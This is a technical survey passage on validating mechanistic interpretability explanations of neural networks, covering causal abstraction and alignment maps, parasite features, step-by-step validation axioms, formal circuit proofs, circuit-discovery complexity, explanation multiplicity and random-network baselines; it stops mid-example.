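In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, including some that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

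The reply is right that a direction can be genuine even if the network ignores part of it. Suppose two neurons are both 1 when a concept applies and both 0 when it doesn't, but later layers read only the second. Swapping the direction (0.71, 0.71) then gives the same result as swapping the whole layer. In the dormant-neuron example, swapping the whole layer had no effect. That is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because a layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and swapping one direction could separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but think it unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

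Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since extended the objection to directions the network does use. They imagine adding to an English language model a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping the combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender.

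Testing ordinary accuracy would expose this rule, because the unaltered model predicts "is" after both "the man" and "the woman", but not a spurious variable in an algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues used linear alignment maps, which are only slightly more flexible than rotations, and found such parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that behaving like the algorithm's variable under intervention is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

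### What does it take to implement an algorithm?

Putnam's argument about automata suggests that a physical system doesn't carry out a computation just because its states can be matched to the computation's states. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe its variables with an invertible translation, such as a rotation, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the result.

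The definition depends on which translations we allow. With no limits, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, under mild assumptions, which a later section discusses. One of their examples shows what a loose translation lets in. A circuit solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. The first, d₁, says whether the left pair matches. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects at once and copies to the output. No variable stands for R, but [d₁ = d₂] always has the same value as R. The translation

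(d₁, d₂) → (d₁, [d₁ = d₂])

therefore turns the circuit into the usual algorithm. For the base (△, △, △, □), d₁ is true and d₂ is false. To make L false and leave R alone, we have to set d₁ to false and d₂ to true. The output becomes "true", as the algorithm requires, but only because we wrote the answer into d₂ ourselves.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, because the translation lets us fully control the output in the algorithm's terms, but they don't think every implementation provides a good explanation.

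If a variable R means "these two objects are the same" because of its role in the algorithm, the activations mapped to R can inherit that meaning. The paper adopts Harding's criterion from the first section, under which the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Interchange interventions mainly provide evidence that the system uses the information.

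Misrepresentation is hard to account for if we always choose the algorithm with the highest IIA. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same and so gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly, and under it the activations correctly represent "the same, or this one pair". To say that the network misrepresents the pair, as seems natural, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm with a slightly lower IIA, so the highest score can't always decide what a feature represents.

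Geiger, Harding and Icard justify such preferences by the predictions an explanation allows. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses a general algorithm for comparing pairs, we would expect them to compare pairs of arrows equally well, provided they can tell up from down. For a network, this kind of prediction is reliable only if new objects affect the same internal variable as the old ones, and we have little reason to expect that when the mapping is contrived. Variables that researchers locate with linear maps have been more useful for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used such variables to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

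## How can a translation of the whole computation be checked step by step?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends only on the network's final outputs, so a proposed algorithm can score well even if some of its intermediate steps are wrong, as long as the mistakes don't affect the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions, or axioms, that also compare the algorithm's intermediate steps with the network's.

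The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs that dates from the 1970s. An analyst can track a simple property of each number, such as whether it is positive or negative, instead of running the program on every possible number. If the program multiplies two negative numbers, the result is positive, whatever the numbers are. The analysis needs rules for translating between actual values and simplified ones, and each simplified step has to agree with the actual one.

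### Translating in both directions

Suppose we split a network into parts, such as its layers, and part i turns the activations hᵢ₋₁ into hᵢ. The interpretation is a program with the same number of steps, which works on symbols that people can read. Its step gᵢ turns the symbols sᵢ₋₁ into sᵢ. Two functions connect the network to the program after each part:

- The abstraction function αᵢ turns activations into symbols, much as a probe does.
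- The concretization function γᵢ turns symbols into activations.

The program starts from s₀ = α₀(x), a readable version of the input. If Rᵢ is the rest of the network after part i, so that Rᵢ(hᵢ) is the output y, the four axioms are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | From the network's own state, step i gives the right next symbols | gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)) = αᵢ(hᵢ) |
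| Prefix equivalence | From the input, the first i steps give the right symbols | sᵢ = αᵢ(hᵢ) |
| Component replaceability | Replacing part i with step i leaves the output alone | Rᵢ(γᵢ(gᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)))) = y |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the first i parts with the first i steps leaves the output alone | Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = y |

Exact agreement on every input is too strict a requirement for a trained network, so each equation only has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, for every i. To estimate ε, one runs the network and the program on test inputs and counts the failures. The inputs don't need labels, because the program is compared with the network, not with the correct answers.

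The four-picture network from the first section shows why the axioms compare internal states as well as outputs. Its first neuron adds "has wheels" to "is red", and its second neuron copies "is red". Suitable translations are

α(first, second) = (first − second, second)

γ(wheels, red) = (wheels + red, red)

For the red car, α turns the activations (2, 1) into the symbols (1, 1), and γ turns those symbols back into (2, 1). Suppose a mistaken interpretation always gives "no wheels". For the red car it gives the symbols (0, 1), which γ turns into the activations (1, 1). The output copies the second neuron, so it is still 1. This interpretation passes both replaceability checks on all four pictures, but it fails both equivalence checks on the two cars.

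The replaceability checks, unlike interchange interventions, insert activations that stand for the same input, so the output should never change. The axioms therefore don't test what would happen if a variable took another value. Palumbo and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary.

### Why checking each step separately isn't enough

If every step errs on at most a share ε₀ of inputs, the first i steps together err on at most a share iε₀. This is because the program's state can be wrong after step i only if it was already wrong or step i made a new mistake. With ten steps that each err on 2% of inputs, the total error is at most 20%. If the mistakes were independent, it would be about 18%. With fifty such steps, the bound is 100%, which is too loose to be useful.

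For outputs, even this weak guarantee fails without strong extra assumptions. Suppose step 1 gets a symbol wrong, but the difference doesn't affect the output of the network's later layers. Replacing part 1 alone is then harmless, and so is replacing part 2 alone, because that check gives step 2 the correct symbols from the real network. But when the two steps run together, step 2 receives the wrong symbol and may turn it into a wrong answer. This could happen on every input, even if each step passes its own check on all of them.

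### A network that tries out solutions

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that they had trained to solve 2-SAT, a logic problem. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)" true. Setting p to true and q and r to false works for this formula. The network had two layers and received formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

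Transformers use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the text. In the first layer, the position of the second variable in each clause drew mainly on the two variables of that clause, which suggested that the layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each tended to be active on formulas satisfied by particular assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all.

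The resulting program parses the formula, works out which of the 34 neurons should be active, and answers "satisfiable" if at least one is.

The researchers wrote a simple and a detailed version of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any of a few listed assignments satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which also allow an assignment to switch a neuron off. For example, one neuron's simple rule requires a single assignment to satisfy the formula, while its detailed rule also requires that two others do not satisfy it.

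| What the check compares | Parsing | Neurons, detailed rules | Neurons, simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 |
| Outputs after replacement | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

These numbers are upper limits on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The checks of single steps and of prefixes gave the same results because the parsing step made no mistakes in any of the 80,000 test formulas. The first number also comes from this result. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − ε)^80,000, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/80,000.

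The perfect score for parsing depends on treating "p or q" and "q or p" as the same clause. If the order must also match, the bound rises to 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable because order doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second layer. But replacing the first layer's activations with standard ones for each clause still changed about 4% of the answers, so the symbols can match perfectly and still leave out something that later layers use.

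Of the two versions of the second step, the detailed rules predict the neurons better, with an error bound of 0.182 against 0.309 for the simple rules. A prediction counts as right only if it is right for all 34 neurons, so the error for a typical neuron is much lower. But the simple rules look better on outputs, with 0.0029 against 0.0128.

Comparing outputs favours the simple rules, although they describe the neurons less accurately. Together they cover all 32 assignments, so the program answers "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable and disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong. Any correct 2-SAT solver would agree with the network's answers just as often, whatever its method. The detailed rules miss two assignments, including "true, false, true, false, false". If that is a formula's only solution, no neuron in the detailed version is active and the program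 wrongly answers "unsatisfiable".

The output scores also depended on a convenient choice of the concretization function γ. The abstraction function counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the bounds rose to 0.249 for the detailed rules and 0.135 for the simple ones. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to combine to produce the answer "satisfiable", so the rule that any active neuron is enough is a simplification that the boost makes workable.

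To see how mistakes spread, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones. The separate checks of the second and third steps didn't change, but prefix equivalence revealed the damage. For the detailed rules, its bound rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the final answer. Errors can also shrink, since the last step needs only one active neuron and many mistakes about neurons therefore don't affect the final answer. So the errors of single steps don't predict the total error in either direction.

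### When do two states count as the same?

The second case study used a well-known network from Nanda and colleagues (2023) that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In their interpretation, the network first turns a and b into sines and cosines at five frequencies, then uses trigonometric identities to get the sines and cosines for a + b. Finally, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency w and every possible answer c, and outputs the c for which these values have the largest sum.

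Nanda and colleagues had offered evidence much like what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms. To apply the two equivalence axioms, one must decide what counts as equal, because the intermediate symbols are real numbers and would almost never match exactly. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as the same if they have identical effects on the final answer, in both the network and the program. Under this rule, no test case failed, which gives a bound of 0.000335. When they instead rounded the sines and cosines to one decimal place, the error was 1.

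Neither number is enough to tell whether the network computes these sines and cosines. The first rule ignores every difference that doesn't affect the output, so it removes much of what the equivalence axioms add to a comparison of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Rounding is harsh because it treats 0.249 and 0.251 as different, since they round to 0.2 and 0.3, and because all ten numbers have to match at once. Reporting how far apart the numbers are would be more informative.

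Whether an interpretation passes also depends on which translation functions are allowed. Suppose a network stores 1/x where the interpretation has x. If α has to be linear, it can't turn 1/x into x for more than two values of x, so prefix equivalence fails. If α can be any function, it can compute the reciprocal itself, and the interpretation passes. The axioms are therefore much stricter when α and γ are simple, and the important calculations should be in the program, where people can see them.

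A step-by-step check also needs a complete interpretation, and many published interpretations are incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues outlined a test of the best-known account of how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John in the previous section. They didn't run it because the account doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of parts that do the same job, or whether one signal identifies a name by the word itself or by its position.

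### Proving agreement over a whole region

The error bounds for 2-SAT apply only to formulas generated in the same way as the test set. The interpretation could still always fail on some family of unusual formulas, and ruling that out requires a proof.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour while the other components stay fixed. It doesn't give the components a meaning, but it narrows down which ones an interpretation has to explain. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's, not only for a given picture but for every picture in a small region around it:

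|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then determines whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The search starts with all the components and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a component out only if the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds.

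For comparison, they ran the same search but compared outputs only on the given pictures, three at a time. They then used the verifier to test how many of the resulting circuits also met the guarantee for the surrounding region.

| Task | Components in the network | Kept when testing on pictures | Share that met the guarantee | Kept with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
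| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits all met the guarantee by construction and were only slightly larger. The search without proofs took less than a second. However, three pictures is a very small sample, and testing more points in the region would probably have closed part of the gap.

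The guarantees are also modest. For the digits, they cover changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the proved circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, so they hardly simplified the network. For the three classification tasks, the condition covers only the score for the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 or 5 points, so a circuit can meet it and still choose a different class.

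The second guarantee is that the circuit works whatever the components outside it do. Researchers usually fix those components at zero or at their average, which is somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to work for every set of values that the other components can have when the input is in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed values met this condition. The search with proofs again succeeded every time, but for everyday objects it kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

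### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to evaluate the interpretation itself. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model.

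An interpretation can make the proof shorter. These models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number they attend to. Different proofs use more or less of this account:

- One proof uses the fact that a model like this is right on any input if it is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers. Checking only those takes about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.
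- Shorter proofs use the whole interpretation. For example, they treat numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about them. One of these takes about 2 million operations, but proves an accuracy of only 70.2%.

Wherever the interpretation leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst case for the missing part, so a poor interpretation gives a weak bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this across their models. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be stronger for models where this assumption was closer to the truth.

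A weak bound doesn't always mean a bad interpretation, though. For one proof, adding up the error terms more carefully raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. In another, the researchers simplified each of several matrices slightly and then assumed that all the small errors reinforced each other. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing. In the real model the errors mostly don't build up, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues, whose model had only one layer, consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

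These theorems are about accuracy and don't involve concepts, so a bad measurement of "wheels" can't invalidate them, as it could the Con_spec proofs. But they prove only that an interpretation's simplifications lose little accuracy, not that the names in it are right.

### How hard is it to find an explanation?

Checking the four axioms on a sample takes little computation, because it only requires running the network and the program. Finding a good explanation can be much harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find one for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of most transformers.

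One of their problems is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for one input x. They prove this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, since you only have to run it on x, but no method can always find such a circuit in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is even harder if the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, because just checking a proposed circuit may require testing a vast number of inputs.

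Under standard assumptions, finding the smallest circuit remains hard even for shallow networks or when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set to patch so that the network gives a chosen output.

Some more modest problems are easy. For example, given two sets of inputs, one can quickly find every neuron whose activation is above a threshold on every input in the first set and below it on every input in the second, because one can test each neuron separately. This resembles the search for single matching units in the section on sets of inputs.

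Another easy problem is to find a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without. If we remove the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the network works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit left just before that point quasi-minimal, since it may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

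They suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, work well because they solve this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits are often larger than necessary, and why they can match the network on the test inputs but not on other inputs.

Assuming that P and NP differ, the theorems rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. They concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Training might produce structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For a single input, one can translate the search for a small circuit into a logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

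Later work is consistent with these limits. Hadad and colleagues show how a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck. Take a network that computes

y = x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

Removing either ReLU term changes the output for positive x, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their two guarantees have this property. With those combinations, the search ends with a circuit that breaks if any group of its components is removed, though a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network. The search needs only one check per component, but each check is an NP-hard verification problem. They limited the main work on each verification query to 45 seconds, and some queries ended without an answer.

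*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and introduces CircuitLasso, a method for finding circuits in language models. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it considers. A fast method can find useful circuits without always finding the smallest one, so this is consistent with the hardness results. Researchers still have to check separately whether the circuit behaves like the network, and on which inputs.

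## If many mappings pass the tests, what does passing show?

Researchers usually restrict alignment maps to rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under five assumptions that, if the maps aren't limited further, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Without such limits, a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can't show which algorithm the network uses, because every algorithm for the task can reach it.

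### Why every algorithm fits

The theorem assumes that:

- one could list the possible inputs in order, even if the list never ends, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
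- the network answers correctly on every input.

In the hierarchical equality task, the answer is "true" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With two shapes there are 16 possible inputs, which we can number 1 to 16. If they all produce different activations, an alignment map can turn the activations for input n into the coordinates (n, n). We can assign the first coordinate to L, the variable for whether the left pair matches, because n identifies the input and the input determines L.

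Let input 2 be the base (△, △, △, □) and input 9 the source (□, △, △, △). Swapping the first coordinate gives (9, 2). Every input gives two equal coordinates, so no input produces (9, 2), and we can map it back to any activations that no input produces. The algorithm's answer after this swap is "true", so we choose activations that make the later layers output "true". Doing this for all 240 pairs of different inputs makes IIA 100%.

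The resulting map is a lookup table. Whoever builds it has to work out the 240 answers beforehand. The network provides only distinct activations for each input and a way to produce each output. A similar table would work for an algorithm that stores the first object or any other property of the input.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks that discard information. The hand-built network in the section on causal abstraction produces the same activations for a left pair of two triangles as for a left pair of two squares, so no map could recover the first object from them. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs, if it calculates with unlimited precision. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The assumption about outputs can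 fail too, because some language models can't make every token the most likely one, though this seems to be rare.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

A map can exist even if no one can find it. To see what they could find through training, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS), but replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network whose size they could vary.

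With rotations, the obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality fitted the first layer well but not the third. The more flexible map made it fit all three layers almost perfectly, which removed this evidence about where the network performs each step. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two, then answers with the other name. The flexible map reached near-perfect IIA on models with random weights at all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest models after full training, even though these models never learn the task.

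The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start. Since a random network can't identify who receives the drink, the map must have supplied that ability.

However, the algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a suitable map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, apparently by memorising them. It apparently couldn't memorise 1.28 million examples, and didn't exceed 55% even on that training data.

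This information was also hard to extract from the network. In the third layer, inputs that agreed on both equalities could be as little as 0.0003 apart, while the smallest distance between inputs that disagreed was about 0.015. A map of limited size therefore distinguished an algorithm whose variables the network represents clearly from one whose variable it has almost discarded. But the result depended on the map's size, and we don't know in advance which size is right.

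This is the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss whatever a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can't rule out any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

### Can new inputs expose the lookup table?

The theorem guarantees a map for a known set of inputs, but not that the map will work on inputs left out of its training. Sutter and colleagues tested maps on new inputs in their main experiments, and the random networks scored well on new objects and new sentences. But the sentences used the same names as the training data. When tested on names it had never seen, the map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model and remained perfect on the trained one.

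New inputs can therefore expose a lookup table, but only if they differ from the old ones in a way that the table depends on. The researchers tried the new names with only one algorithm, so we don't know whether the names would also rule out a wrong algorithm for the trained model.

Another reply is to keep the maps linear. On the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but can't justify it formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task too.

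Researchers can report the simplest map that works instead of choosing one kind of map. For the Pythia model, only the largest maps fitted the algorithm at the start of training. Later, maps with one or two layers were enough, and by the end a linear map was nearly enough. This change is better evidence that the model learned something like the algorithm than a perfect score from the largest map, because the largest map could score perfectly before the model had learned anything.

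### The same dispute about probes

Researchers had argued about the complexity of probes several years earlier, because a powerful probe can succeed by doing the processing itself.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

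Suppose a large probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a small probe scores 95% and 70% on the same tasks. The small probe provides better evidence about the network, because the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words.

Voita and Titov (2020) instead used description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes", a lookup table takes about 1,000 bits, about as many as sending the labels directly. If a simple probe takes 50 bits to describe and its mistakes take 100 bits to correct, the total is only 150 bits.

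Both ideas could help with alignment maps, and Arora and colleagues (2024) have used control tasks for this. A table of answers for every pair of inputs would have a very long description. But neither measure determines how much complexity is too much. If a network uses a complicated code, a map that decodes it will also have a long description. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers never settled this question.

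### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

The most direct answer from 2026, Sutter and colleagues' *Parasite Features*, makes linear maps look less safe. The paper shows that even a linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose a layer contains a number u, which is 1 if an addition involves carrying a one and −1 if it doesn't, but which the later layers ignore. Another number, s, is the same for every input, but raising it by more than 3 would raise the answer by 10. Consider the alignment map

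z₁ = u, z₂ = s − ku

If we replace z₁ with its value for a source input and convert back, s becomes

s + k(u_source − u_base)

With k = 2, swapping in a carry from another addition raises s by 4, which is enough to change the answer. The map makes an unused signal look like the variable that controls carrying.

A rotation is more limited. If we swap one direction at an angle θ to the u-axis, s changes by sin θ cos θ (u_source − u_base), which is at most half the difference in u. In this example the maximum change is 1, which is too small to change the answer. Rotations can still join unrelated directions when the numbers are more favourable, and Sutter and colleagues prove versions of the result for both kinds of map.

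They found what looks like a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81. No rotation they trained could do this reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates could.

Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them to add. The model might have compensated for the loss, but other evidence also counts against a real carry variable. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane formed by the two dimensions, but when the researchers moved activations around that plane, the answers changed along the other diagonal. By contrast, for a feature that the model does use, the one that makes verbs agree with singular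 or plural subjects, the unaltered inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

The carry signal could also be matched to directions that changed the sum by amounts other than 10, which no rule for carrying would predict. Testing a deliberately wrong rule like this is a useful control for any alignment map. If the wrong rule fits as well as the proposed one, the proposed rule's good fit is weak evidence for it.

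### Several explanations of one small network

Even without any flexible map, the evidence may not single out one explanation. A network with two neurons can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0. We can read h₁ as "a and not b", h₂ as "b and not a", and the output as "h₁ or h₂". Because the two neurons are never both active, "exactly one of h₁ and h₂" describes the output equally well. We could also treat a neuron's 0 as "true" and its 1 as "false", which turns h₁ into "b or not a". With two choices for each neuron and two for the output rule, eight interpretations fit every input.

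An interchange intervention can eliminate half of them. If we take h₁ from the run on (1, 0) and put it into the run on (0, 1), both neurons are active and the output is 1, so the output rule is "or". The remaining four interpretations differ only in which activation we call "true". Most people would consider them the same explanation in different words.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict more seriously. They call two explanations incompatible if both describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. One of their networks, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough to check every candidate explanation.

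They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that matched its activations at every step. They also started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that implement it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted the same network with an IIA of 100%, each in more than one place.

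This search assigned variables to groups of neurons without the invertible networks that Sutter and colleagues used, so restricting the map to something simple doesn't guarantee a unique answer. It is unclear how common such conflicts are in large models, where checking every candidate is impossible, but a larger network also has many more candidates.

### How much depends on the analyst?

Researchers usually report one circuit, found with one set of choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much the result depends on those choices. The practical concern was that the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would report a contradictory one.

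Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, again using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The settings included how to ablate a component, how to score a circuit and which threshold to use for its size, and every option came from published work. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the relevant components were few or many, and whether they were mostly in early, middle or late layers.

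Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour is located in many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is located in a few components, mostly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their combined connections.

Using the same score for every circuit lowered the disagreement to 59%, a larger drop than any other single setting produced. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits are therefore more consistent than chance, but about one pair in four still differ on which layers matter most.

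Different circuits might still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in another study. Mahale argues that these circuits don't, because they succeeded on the same examples no more often than chance would predict. But a third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right on only about half the examples. Two such circuits may disagree because neither explains the behaviour. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their lack of correlation only shows that they failed on different examples.

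Méloux and colleagues found that explanations with perfect scores can conflict, while Mahale found that accepted methods often return conflicting explanations, including some with poor scores. A stricter minimum score would reduce the conflicts Mahale found, but not those between explanations with perfect scores. Mahale's figures come from one model and one task.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

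In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks: running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. It tries this with BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The standard correction for multiple tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is a different problem, because even random weights can pass on information about which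 words a sentence contains.

Repeating the analysis on B random networks turns the comparison into a test. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. Other baselines randomise a single block of layers, to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or use a checkpoint from earlier in training. Several of these baselines take little compute even for large models.

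This test would have detected the problem with the Pythia models. The largest alignment map scored about 100% on both trained and random networks, so its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. It also doesn't show that the trained network lacks the algorithm, since a score that is always near 100% can't reveal a difference. Testing on new names lowered the random model's score, which made the comparison informative.

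Random networks are less useful for choosing between explanations. If two incompatible algorithms both score 100% on a trained network and 60% on random ones, the test supports both. A misleading carry variable could also pass if it depends on a direction that changes sums and exists only in a trained model. Random baselines are worth using because they rule out some false discoveries, but they can't show that an explanation is unique.

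### Which differences between mappings matter?

Some apparent conflicts are harmless, such as when two runs of DAS choose different axes within the same block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, published in October 2026, establishes exactly which changes of this kind are always safe.

Suppose each concept has its own block of coordinates, and we intervene only on whole blocks. Then a change of representation preserves every abstraction built on these blocks if and only if it applies an invertible function within each block and then possibly rearranges the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept.

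To see what goes wrong when a change mixes blocks, take two concepts stored as x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and define new coordinates

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

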